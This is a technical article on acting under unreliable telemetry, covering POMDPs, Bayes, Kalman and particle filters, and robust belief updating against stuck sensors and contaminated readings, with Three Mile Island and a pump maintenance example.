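# Acting on unreliable observations: belief, calibrated confidence and decision-making when telemetry may be corrupted

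## Hidden states, telemetry and the ways it goes wrong

Acting on unreliable observations means choosing what to do when the only evidence about a system comes from readings that may be noisy, missing or false. Plant operators, pilots, robots and programs that run machinery all face this problem, and work on it draws on control engineering, statistics and artificial intelligence. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a well-documented case.

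According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, at about 4 a.m. on March 28 a fault stopped the main pumps from sending water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor core. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should have closed once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open. Cooling water poured out as steam while instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed.

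One of those instruments was a light added after an incident a year earlier, when the same valve had also stuck open. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

The operators had no direct measurement of the water over the core either. In normal operation the reactor vessel was always full, so its designers had seen no need for a level gauge. The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the circuit's pressure. That level was high, so they assumed water covered the core. They cut back the emergency cooling water to keep the pressurizer from filling completely. They also turned off the reactor coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated and partly melted.

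The light worked as wired, but the mistake was to assume that it showed the valve's position. Once the signal had been sent, the light looked the same whether the valve was open or shut, so it was no evidence of the valve's position.

### States, readings and policies

The state of a system is the set of facts about it that determine what happens next. At Three Mile Island, it included the position of the valve and the amount of water in the vessel. The agent, meaning whoever or whatever chooses the actions, usually cannot see the state. Instead, it receives an observation, or reading, at each step, such as a sensor value. Telemetry is the stream of such readings from a system that the agent cannot inspect directly. The observation model gives the probability of each reading for each true state and last action. The operators used an informal observation model when they took the light's reading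 as a sign that the valve was closed.

The standard mathematical form of the problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the system got there. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, described the general framework, operations researchers developed it, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected it to artificial intelligence. In their notation a POMDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

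- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions.
- T is the transition function: T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the state becomes s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s. A cost is a negative reward.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O is the observation model: O(s′, a, o) is the probability of reading o after action a has led to state s′.

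Many versions, including the one in *Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026), add two more items to the tuple. The first is b₀, the probability of each state at the start. The second is a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ. The agent then aims to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards. Equivalently, the process can be treated as ending at each step with probability 1 − γ.

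The history is the full record of past actions and observations, and a policy is a rule that picks an action for every history. Histories grow without limit, so agents work with a summary of them. One such summary is the belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that if the belief is computed properly, no further detail of the history would tell the agent more about the present state. A policy can therefore map beliefs to actions.

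An agent needs to keep track of more than its single best guess about the hidden state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it kept only the likelier floor, it would set off confidently, but if it keeps both possibilities, it can work out that reading a sign on the wall is worth the delay. A POMDP needs no special category for information-gathering actions, because every action may both change the state and bring information, and the policy weighs the two effects together.

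### A pump and its sensor

Machine maintenance has been a standard example since the early years of the field. Smallwood and Sondik used it in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), where a controller sees outputs that are "only probabilistically related" to the machine's internal condition. The running example here is also a machine, a pump that is either sound or failing. At each step its sensor reads either "warning" or "normal", and the agent can let the pump run, inspect it or overhaul it. A failing pump stays failing until someone overhauls it. An inspection reveals the pump's true condition.

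| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability that the pump is failing at the start | 0.02 |
| Probability, per step, that a sound pump begins to fail | 0.02 |
| Probability of "warning" when the pump is failing | 0.9 |
| Probability of "warning" when the pump is sound | 0.1 |
| Cost of a step with a failing pump | 50 |
| Cost of an overhaul | 20 |
| Cost of an inspection | 3 |

The state is the pump's condition, and the observations are the two sensor readings and the two possible findings of an inspection. The second row of the table belongs to T, the two "warning" rows to O and the costs to R.

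The weight of a reading as evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the reading in one state divided by its probability in the other. A "warning" is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable from a failing pump as from a sound one, and a "normal" is 9 times as probable from a sound pump as from a failing one.

### Kinds of corruption

Corruption is any departure of the readings from the observation model that the agent assumes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers sensors that measure a car's surroundings and classifies their faults mainly by cause: hardware wear or malfunction, environmental interference with the signal, and failures that appear only when several causes act at once. It also classifies faults by timing as permanent, intermittent or transient, following ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles.

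*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults by their effect on the data. Value faults, such as drift, noise and spikes, change the recorded numbers. Timing faults stretch or compress the record, and availability faults, such as gaps and frozen readings, remove information. Whether a fault is visible matters a good deal to an agent that has to act. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but producing wrong data. A stuck sensor belongs to the second group. It reports one fixed value for longer than expected, and that value may be well inside the normal range.

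These schemes cover accidental corruption. If an adversary may be choosing the readings, or the agent itself may be disturbing them, a description of the corruption must state who or what causes it, when it happens, and how far it can move the readings. The table gives all three for the pump.

| Type | Cause | When and how much | On the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Chance in the measurement | Any step, at fixed rates | A sound pump gives a "warning" one step in ten |
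| Missing data | Broken link, lost power | Some steps; no reading arrives | A loose cable leaves a gap in the record |
| Drift | Wear, aging | Grows slowly | Over a year, the rate of false warnings creeps from 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Stuck sensor | Hardware fault | From onset until the fault ends; one constant value | The sensor gives "normal" whatever the pump does |
| Huber contamination | Glitches of any origin | Random steps, at a limited rate; arbitrary values | Radio interference overwrites one reading in twenty |
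| Small bounded changes | Adversary or poor calibration | Every step, each change below a fixed limit | Someone shaves up to 2% off each vibration measurement behind the sensor, and borderline warnings become "normal" |
| Captured sensors | Adversary | Every step, arbitrary values, but only on a fixed set of sensors | The pump has five sensors and an intruder dictates the output of two |
| Replayed data | Adversary | A period the adversary picks; genuine but old readings | An intruder plays back last month's readings, when the pump was sound |
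| Self-caused changes | The agent | Whenever its actions affect the sensor | The agent turns down the sensor's sensitivity and the warnings stop |

Random noise is in the table for comparison. As long as the observation model includes it, it does not count as corruption.

In Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, each reading comes from the assumed distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε, giving an overall distribution of (1 − ε)P + εQ. Q can be any distribution, and only the contamination rate ε is limited. Small bounded changes can affect every reading but can't move any of them far. With captured sensors, the limit is on the number of sensors. A defense has to match the limit. Discarding extreme values helps against rare glitches but not against a 2% reduction in every measurement. A majority vote among five sensors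 still works if two are captured but fails if all five drift together.

Windmann and colleagues found a similar dependence among ordinary faults. They trained forecasting models on real records of air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeway traffic, then injected faults into the inputs. Where value faults caused most of the damage, training on worst-case perturbations and training on random ones reduced it most. On the traffic data, missing or frozen readings caused most of the damage, and training on simulated sensor faults helped more, even though these differed from the faults in the test. The models most accurate on clean data could also degrade sharply, so accuracy in normal operation is a poor guide to which model will stay accurate when faults occur.

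A gap in the data can itself be evidence, so it matters why the data are missing. Wendland and colleagues apply a classification from statistics to POMDPs and illustrate it with a doctor reading a patient's temperature and heart rate. If a loosely attached thermometer drops readings regardless of the patient's condition, the data are missing completely at random. If the displayed temperature affects whether the heart rate goes missing, the data are missing at random, a confusing name for gaps that depend only on values the doctor can still see. If the temperature affects whether its own reading goes missing, the data are missing not at random.

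They prove that in the first two cases the probabilities of a gap cancel out of the belief update, so an agent can keep a correct belief without knowing them. It still needs them to compute a good policy, because they determine which beliefs it is likely to hold later. In the remaining case, the probabilities may not cancel. Suppose a failing pump shakes its cable loose on half of all steps and a sound pump on one in twenty. A gap is then ten times as probable from a failing pump, which makes it slightly stronger evidence of trouble than a "warning", and an agent that ignores gaps loses that evidence.

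### Why described noise is harmless and undescribed corruption is not

Of 10,000 pumps at the start of the example, about 200 are failing and 9,800 are sound. The first reading is a "warning" for 180 of the failing pumps and 980 of the sound ones. Of the 1,160 pumps with a warning, 180 are failing, or 15.5%. An agent that knows the numbers in the table gets the same figure from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Most of the warnings are false, but the agent's belief is still right because the observation model accounts for false warnings. A better sensor would separate the pumps more sharply and save money, but noise of this sort does not mislead the agent.

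If the sensors drift until a sound pump gives a "warning" three times in ten, the first reading is a "warning" for 2,940 sound pumps and, as before, for 180 failing ones, so only 5.8% of the pumps with a warning are failing. An agent that knows about the drift again gets the right answer, 5.8%. An agent with the same sensor and readings but the old observation model still arrives at 15.5%, more than two and a half times the true figure.

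Even with correct error rates, an agent can become overconfident if a sensor repeats its errors. In the observation model, each reading depends only on the current state and the last action, so for a given state, an error at one step does not make an error at the next more likely. Suppose instead that each sensor keeps repeating its first reading. Over the 10,000 pumps the rates are still 0.9 and 0.1, and any audit of first readings would confirm them. If a second "warning" arrives before the pump has had time to change, the agent treats it as fresh evidence, multiplies the odds by 9 again and reaches a belief of 62%. The true share of failing pumps is still 15.5%, because the second reading added no information.

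The gap between belief and fact can grow very large over a longer run. If the sensor sticks at "normal" from the first step and the agent, seeing no warnings, leaves the pump alone, the probability that the pump is failing reaches 64% after fifty steps. The agent's estimate stays at about 0.25%, because each "normal" reading cancels the small rise in risk from the passing step. The readings did contain evidence that something was wrong, since a sound pump with a working sensor produces fifty "normal" readings in a row only about once in 200 runs. The plain update ignores this evidence because it only compares the two states with each other. "Normal" favors "sound" in that comparison, even though the whole sequence is improbable under both states.

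Kaelbling and colleagues say their method requires "a complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics. In principle, a designer can include any foreseen fault in the model by making the sensor's condition part of the hidden state, so that "the sensor is stuck" becomes one more possibility with its own probability. This does not work for faults that nobody foresaw.

An experiment on a diesel engine gives some idea of how badly a fixed list of faults can fail. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (Dahiya and Gupta, 2026) describes a diagnoser that names the faulty sensor and the type of fault. It uses trained statistical models instead of a Bayesian belief update, but it also starts from a fixed list of five fault types: offsets, scaling errors, added noise, intermittent zeros and capped readings. It declines to answer when its estimated chance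 of being right is too low. On these five types, it issued a diagnosis for 77.3% of the test groups, and 92.1% of those diagnoses were correct, though fewer than two thirds were correct for scaling errors and capped readings.

The two researchers then injected faults from outside the list, namely stuck readings, offsets that varied with engine load, and simultaneous faults in two sensors. The diagnoser gave one of its five familiar labels to between 90.2% and 98.5% of the cases in each group. Its option to decline doubtful cases did not reliably catch the unfamiliar faults. All the faults were synthetic and based on measurements of a single engine in steady operation, so the percentages may not hold for trucks on the road.

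Dahiya and Gupta also point out that an alarm from their system does not confirm a sensor failure, because a physical change in the engine or an error in the model can trigger it too. The pump's agent has the same problem with a long run of warnings, which could come from a failing pump or a failing sensor. The agent cannot tell which from the readings unless it has some idea of how each one fails.

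## How an agent updates its belief from noisy readings

A filter is a procedure that updates a belief each time a reading arrives. The exact filter for a POMDP is the Bayes filter, and each of its updates has two steps. The agent first allows for how the system may have changed since the last reading, then takes the new reading into account. The pump calculation that gave a 15.5% chance of failure after one "warning" used only the second step, because it treated the reading as taken at the start, before the pump could change.

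Prediction carries the old belief b through the transition function:

b⁻(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Here b⁻ is the belief after action a but before the new reading. Correction then multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the probability of the reading o in that state, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b⁻(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator sums O(s′, a, o) b⁻(s′) over all states s′. It is the probability of this reading under the model before the reading arrived.

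Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the two steps with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, which the agent recognizes on arrival, and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that hits an end wall stays where it is. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief over the four cells becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Although it has seen only cells that look alike, the agent is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, because if it had been in the second cell, the last move would probably have taken it to the goal.

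### Three warnings in a row

For the pump, prediction adds the 2% chance that a sound pump begins to fail. The starting belief of 0.02 becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396. If the first reading is a "warning", correction gives

0.0396 × 0.9 / (0.0396 × 0.9 + 0.9604 × 0.1) = 0.271

Two more warnings make failure nearly certain.

| Reading | Belief in failure after prediction | Probability the model gave to the reading | Belief in failure after correction |
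|---|---|---|---|
| First "warning" | 0.040 | 0.132 | 0.271 |
| Second "warning" | 0.285 | 0.328 | 0.782 |
| Third "warning" | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.971 |

If the readings are all "normal" instead, the belief falls to 0.0046, then 0.0028, and settles at 0.00255, the same level as when the sensor is stuck at "normal".

The same formula applies to an inspection. A finding of "failing" has probability 1 if the pump is failing and 0 if it is sound, so correction raises the belief that the pump is failing to 1.

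The same recursion appears in quickest change detection, the study of how to spot an abrupt change in a data stream soon after it happens. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field's theory to Shiryaev's work in the 1960s.

### Adding up the weight of evidence

The correction is simpler in odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of soundness. A "warning" multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, 9, and a "normal" divides them by 9. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition, so each reading adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

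log odds after the reading = log odds before it + log likelihood ratio

Charles Sanders Peirce called such a logarithm "weight of evidence" in 1878. Alan Turing reinvented the idea for wartime codebreaking and gave it units, according to his statistical assistant Good (1979) in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*. The unit for base-10 logarithms is the ban, named after Banbury, where the codebreakers had their scoring sheets printed. Good thought that a tenth of a ban, called a deciban, was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can perceive.

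A "warning" from the pump adds 9.5 decibans to the log odds of failure. The log odds are −13.8 decibans before the first reading and −4.3 after one warning, so failure is still less likely than not. Turing also noted that the expected weight of evidence in favor of a true hypothesis is never negative. A failing pump gives nine warnings for every "normal", so each reading from it raises the log odds of failure by an average of 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × 9.5 = 7.6 decibans.

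The amount that prediction adds to the log odds depends on the current odds. For the pump, prediction turns odds of r into (r + 0.02)/0.98, which raises the log odds a great deal when r is tiny and hardly at all when r is large. However many normal readings have come in, the predicted log odds cannot fall below −16.9 decibans. Without this floor, a year of normal readings would build up confidence that could take another year of warnings to undo.

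Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the corresponding rule for a hidden source that can switch in both directions. This switching limits how certain an agent can become of either state. Certainty that the pump is failing has no such limit, because a failing pump does not repair itself. In one of their experimental tasks, participants judged which of two triangles on a screen had produced each star in a series, while the source switched at a rate they were not told. The switching rates implied by participants' choices followed the true rates imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.72.

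*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) writes the odds out in full as a sum over every step at which the failure might have begun. Each term multiplies the likelihood ratios of the readings since that step. After three warnings, the odds on the pump are 33.2. Failure before the start contributes 15.8 of this, failure at the first step 15.5, at the second 1.7 and at the third 0.2. The recursion gets the same total without storing the readings.

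### Why the belief is enough

An agent that keeps only its belief forgets which readings produced it. It can still choose actions just as well, because if two histories lead to the same belief, the same action is optimal after both.

The argument works backward from the last step. With one step left, the expected reward of action a is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), which depends on the history only through b. So the best last action, and its value, depend only on b. With two steps left, the agent must also consider what it will learn. The probability of each possible reading, Pr(o | a, b), depends only on the belief and the action. The next belief depends only on the present one, the action and the reading, by the filter formulas. The value of that next belief is already known to depend on nothing else. The same reasoning covers three steps, four, and so on. For an endless problem with discount factor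 γ, it leads to the Bellman equation

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

where V(b) is the best achievable expected reward from belief b, and b′ is the belief that follows action a and reading o.

The hidden-state problem has thus become an ordinary Markov decision process whose state is the agent's belief, which the agent always knows. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) points out that this needs no new principle of dynamic programming. The usual backward induction applies, with the belief in place of the state. The agent also saves memory, because it stores one number for the pump instead of every past reading. Its belief about a pump with twenty normal readings matches its belief about one with two hundred to more than ten decimal places, so it should treat them alike.

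In *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Hauskrecht (2011) requires a sufficient statistic, a summary of the agent's history, to give the same probabilities as the full history for both the current state and the next reading. He notes that a belief about the current state fails these conditions when readings or actions take effect after a delay. If a pump reading arrives two steps late, it describes the pump's earlier condition, so the agent needs a belief about that as well. Making the recent past part of the state solves the problem.

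### Continuous states and the Kalman filter

The exact filter needs a probability for every state. A machine with twenty parts, each sound or failing, has about a million states. A continuous quantity such as vibration has infinitely many possible values, so the sum in the prediction step becomes an integral, which usually has no closed-form solution.

One important case does have a solution. Suppose the state x changes linearly, the measurement z is a linear function of it, and all the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve:

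xₜ = F xₜ₋₁ + G uₜ₋₁ + wₜ

zₜ = H xₜ + vₜ

The first line is the state equation, where u is the control input and w is a random disturbance with covariance Q. The second is the measurement equation, where v is measurement noise with covariance R (not the reward function). If the starting belief is also Gaussian, every later belief is Gaussian, so the agent needs to keep only the belief's mean x̂ and covariance P. The Bayes filter then becomes the Kalman filter, published in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960).

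Prediction gives x̂⁻ = F x̂ + G u and P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q. Correction then uses the innovation, z − H x̂⁻, which is the difference between the actual measurement and the predicted one. The gain K sets how much of the innovation to believe:

K = P⁻Hᵀ (H P⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (z − H x̂⁻)

P = (I − K H) P⁻

The agent estimates the vibration behind the pump's warnings in millimeters per second, with F = H = 1 and no control input. Its current estimate is 4.0 with variance 0.20. Random change adds 0.05 to the variance at each step, so P⁻ = 0.25. The measurement noise has variance 0.75, so the gain is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. If the instrument reads 5.2, the innovation is 1.2, the new estimate is 4.0 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 4.3, and its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19.

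Welch and Bishop (2004) describe two limiting cases for the gain in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*. As measurement noise approaches zero, the gain rises until the filter adopts the measurement as its estimate. As the variance of the prediction approaches zero, so does the gain, and new measurements no longer change the estimate.

The formulas for K and P do not include the measurement z, so in this example the gain settles at 0.227 whatever the instrument reads. If a damaged wire produces a reading of 52 instead of 5.2, the estimate jumps from 4 to 16 and the stated variance is still 0.19. The innovation is then 48 standard deviations from zero, which robust versions of the filter take into account but the standard version does not.

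### Particle filters

A Gaussian belief has a single peak. The office robot that is almost certain it is on either the fourth or the seventh floor has a belief with two, and a Kalman filter would place it somewhere between them. A particle filter can represent a belief of any shape. It keeps a large number of guesses, called particles, each a complete possible state, and the share of particles in a region stands for the probability of that region. After drawing the first set from the starting belief, it repeats three steps:

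1. Sample: move each particle at random according to the transition probabilities.
2. Weight: give each particle a weight equal to the probability of the new reading in that particle's state, and scale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Resample: draw a new set of the same size, with replacement, choosing each particle with probability equal to its weight.

The third step copies the particles that fit the readings and discards the others. Without it, a few particles would soon hold almost all the weight, and the computation spent on the rest would be wasted.

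The method fails when no particle is near the true value. Suppose a blade breaks and the pump's vibration jumps from 4 to 12 in one step, while all the particles are between 3 and 5. If the next measurement is 12, even a particle at 5 gets less than a hundred-trillionth of the weight that a particle at 12 would get. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 hides how small they all are, and the particles closest to 5 end up with most of the weight. Resampling copies those particles, so the new set is more tightly bunched than the old one and the filter becomes more certain of a value that is badly wrong.

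Rare states cause a similar problem. If 100 particles all represent a sound pump, there is a 13% chance that none of them begins to fail at the next step. If none does and a "warning" then arrives after a long quiet run, every particle gets the same weight and the estimated probability of failure is zero, whereas the exact filter gives 17%. Using more particles helps, as does scattering a few widely at each step, but the number of particles needed can grow very fast with the number of state variables.

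### Different starting beliefs

The Bayes filter needs a starting belief, which may be little more than a guess. Three agents that use the same model of the pump but start with different beliefs soon agree if they see the same normal readings.

| Normal readings so far | Started at 0.02 | Started at 0.5 | Started at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.0046 | 0.104 | 0.506 |
| 2 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 0.106 |
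| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.0040 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 0.0040 |

Each "normal" reading divides the gap between two agents' odds by 9, which the prediction step reduces slightly to 8.82. With a poorer sensor, agreement takes longer. If the sensor gives a "warning" on 60% of steps when the pump is failing and 40% when it is sound, agents that started with failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.5 are still at 0.040 and 0.059 after ten normal readings. If the two rates are equal, the readings carry no information, and the gap between the agents' probabilities narrows only through the prediction step, taking 34 steps to halve. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, proved that the expected gap shrinks exponentially when readings are informative enough.

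An agent that starts with a probability of exactly 1 that the pump is faulty stays at 1 through any number of normal readings, because multiplying a zero probability of soundness by 9 still gives zero. If an inspection then finds the pump sound, the denominator of the update is zero and the result is undefined.

### When the model is wrong

Agents that share a wrong model also come to agree on a wrong belief, and the error carries over into the values computed with the Bellman equation. Kaelbling and colleagues note that when the problem is restated in terms of beliefs, the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They explain that if the model is correct, the belief matches the true probabilities, so the agent's expected reward is accurate. If the model is incorrect, the belief may not match those probabilities, and the expected reward may be wrong.

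Small errors in the model need not do much harm. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) derives upper bounds on the extra cost in two cases, under certain regularity conditions. In the first, the controller takes its policy from an approximate model but computes its beliefs with the true one. In the second, which is the usual case in practice, it uses the approximate model for both, so the error affects its beliefs as well as its policy. In both cases, the bounds tighten as the approximate transition and observation probabilities approach the true ones.

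A stuck sensor can make an agent almost certain of a failure that hasn't happened. Suppose the pump is sound but its sensor is stuck on "warning". The model gives the first five readings probabilities of 0.13, 0.33, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.90. These rise because each false warning strengthens the agent's belief in failure, which makes the next warning less surprising. After five warnings, that belief is 0.9996.

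This can also happen with a sensor that isn't stuck. Turing's result that evidence favors the truth on average holds only if the likelihood ratios are right. Suppose a worn sensor gives a "warning" on 60% of steps when the pump is sound, but the agent still assumes 10%. Each reading then adds an average of 0.6 × 9.5 − 0.4 × 9.5 = 1.9 decibans in favor of failure. After thirty warnings in fifty readings, the agent gives odds of more than 100 million to one that the sound pump is failing.

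If those warnings are spread evenly through the run, they are improbable in either condition, like the fifty "normal" readings from the stuck sensor. The update again leaves out this evidence, because the correction step divides by the probability of each reading and then discards that probability.

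## Updating a belief when some readings may be false

An agent that considers more possibilities, including some in which the sensor is at fault, can use the evidence that the ordinary two-state filter discards.

### A sensor that may be stuck

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.05 that the sensor is permanently stuck on "normal". The hidden state now includes the condition of both the pump and the sensor, which gives four combinations. A working sensor has the usual error rates, while a stuck one gives "normal" with probability 1 whatever the pump's condition. The Bayes filter updates the probabilities of the four combinations in the same way as it did for the pump's two conditions.

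Twenty "normal" readings arrive while the agent leaves the pump alone. Treating the two sensor conditions separately until the end makes the calculation easiest.

1. If the sensor is stuck, the readings contain no information about the pump. The pump is still sound only if it was sound at the start and did not begin to fail at any of the twenty steps, which has probability 0.98 × 0.98²⁰ = 0.654. The probability that it is failing is 0.346.
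2. If the sensor works, the ordinary filter applies and gives a probability of failure of 0.00255.
3. A stuck sensor produces twenty "normal" readings with probability 1. For a working sensor, the probability is the product of the denominators that the ordinary filter computes and discards. They are 0.868 for the first reading, 0.880 for the second and about 0.882 for each of the rest, and their product is 0.080.
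4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sensor is stuck is 0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.080) = 0.40.
5. The probability that the pump is failing is the average of the two cases, weighted by the probability of each: 0.40 × 0.346 + 0.60 × 0.00255 = 0.14.

The ordinary filter's figure of 0.003 is too low by a factor of more than fifty. The gap widens as the run continues.

| "Normal" readings so far | Probability that the sensor is stuck | Probability that the pump is failing | Ordinary filter's probability of failure |
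|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.003 |

The first two "normal" readings lower the agent's belief in pump failure. Each later one raises it, because a stuck sensor becomes more likely and would not reveal a failure. A single "warning" would rule out a stuck sensor. If it came after the twenty "normal" readings, the agent's belief in failure would rise only from 0.14 to 0.17, the same value the ordinary filter would give at that point.

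Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in several other settings, including police lineups. They took witness error rates from experiments and assumed that one lineup in a hundred is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start even, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one lineup in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The calculation assumes that a biased lineup is biased for every witness, much as a stuck sensor is stuck at every step.

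The starting probability of 0.05 was an assumption, and the result after twenty readings depends heavily on it. If it were 0.01, the probability of failure would be 0.04 instead of 0.14. Each further "normal" multiplies the odds of a stuck sensor by 1/0.882, or about 1.13, so a starting probability of zero would never rise. An agent that started at 0.01 would reach a 40% probability of a stuck sensor about thirteen readings later than one that started at 0.05.

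### When any single reading may be false

A stuck sensor is a specific fault with predictable readings. Glitches may instead replace randomly chosen readings with unpredictable values. This is called Huber contamination, and the agent may know the contamination rate ε without knowing anything about the replacement values.

If ε = 0.1, a failing pump gives a "warning" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when every replacement is a "normal", and 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.91 when every replacement is a "warning". For a sound pump, the corresponding limits are 0.09 and 0.19. The likelihood ratio of a "warning" therefore lies between 0.81/0.19 = 4.3 and 0.91/0.09 = 10.1, compared with 9 in the ordinary filter. The upper limit is above 9 because glitches could happen to give warnings only when the pump is failing.

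After one "warning", the agent's belief in failure is an interval from 0.15 to 0.29. A second "warning" moves it to between 0.46 and 0.82, and a third to between 0.79 and 0.98. More knowledge about the glitches narrows the interval. If the replacements cannot depend on the pump's condition, the interval after one "warning" is 0.16 to 0.27. If each replacement is a coin flip, the belief after one "warning" is a single number again, 0.20.

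An interval like this is a simple case of a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. *An efficient algorithm for estimating state sequences in imprecise hidden Markov models* (2012) uses such sets for systems with hidden states but no actions. Each set has a lower expectation, the smallest expected value among its distributions. A step with a failing pump costs 50, so the belief interval of 0.15 to 0.29 gives an expected cost between 7.5 and 14.7 for a step in the pump's present condition. Complete ignorance corresponds to the set of all distributions, which is different from a belief of 50%. Choosing an action when the expected cost is a range requires another rule, such as preparing for the worst case.

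Possible corruption also limits how much any one reading can prove. If a reading has probability p when the pump is failing and q when it is sound, the smallest likelihood ratio consistent with contamination at rate ε is

(1 − ε)p / ((1 − ε)q + ε)

Even for a perfect sensor, with p = 1 and q = 0, this ratio is only (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01. Suppose an engineer replaces the pump's sensor with one that gives a false "warning" once in a million steps. If no readings were corrupted, a "warning" would now have a likelihood ratio of 900,000. When one reading in ten may be corrupted, the agent can count on a ratio of only 8.1. To be more certain, it needs more readings or fewer glitches.

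Peter Huber built this limit into a statistical test in 1965. The usual test between two hypotheses multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the readings, so one ratio near zero or infinity can ruin the product, as *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) explains. Huber's test first replaces any ratio above an upper limit c″ with c″ and any ratio below a lower limit c′ with c′. He proved that this clipped test has the smallest possible worst-case error. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives the equations for the two limits. For the pump, the upper limit is 4.3, the lower end of the range above, so a "warning" adds 6.3 decibans instead of 9.5.

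With enough contamination, the readings cannot distinguish one condition from another, however many the agent collects. For the pump, this happens at ε = 4/9. If the pump is failing and every replacement is a "normal", a "warning" has probability 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5. If the pump is sound and every replacement is a "warning", the probability is also 5/9 × 0.1 + 4/9 = 0.5.

The clipping limits depend on ε, which an agent rarely knows exactly. Vallinayagam and colleagues constructed worst-case examples, with only three possible readings, in which slightly underestimating ε makes the test no better than guessing, as the sum of its two error probabilities approaches 1 with more data. Slightly overestimating ε can greatly increase the number of readings needed. If the pump's condition is fixed, the clipped test only has to check whether more than half of the readings are warnings, which works for any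 ε below 4/9. The researchers also found that an adversary who sees all the data before choosing what to corrupt is hardly more harmful than one who does not, because a slightly higher ε makes up the difference.

The basic test uses a fixed number of readings. For readings with finitely many possible values, *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) develops a version that adapts as readings arrive and has guarantees on when it stops.

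### Outliers in continuous measurements

A Kalman filter has the same weakness as the unclipped test. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues proved in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) that one false measurement can move the filter's estimate arbitrarily far. In the vibration example, the filter predicted a reading of 4, a damaged wire produced 52, and the estimate jumped to 16.

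The simplest repair is gating, in which the filter ignores any measurement whose innovation is more than, say, three standard deviations from zero. The standard deviation in the example is 1, so the gate rejects the reading of 52. The estimate stays at 4, and its variance rises from 0.20 to 0.25 because the filter has not used a new measurement.

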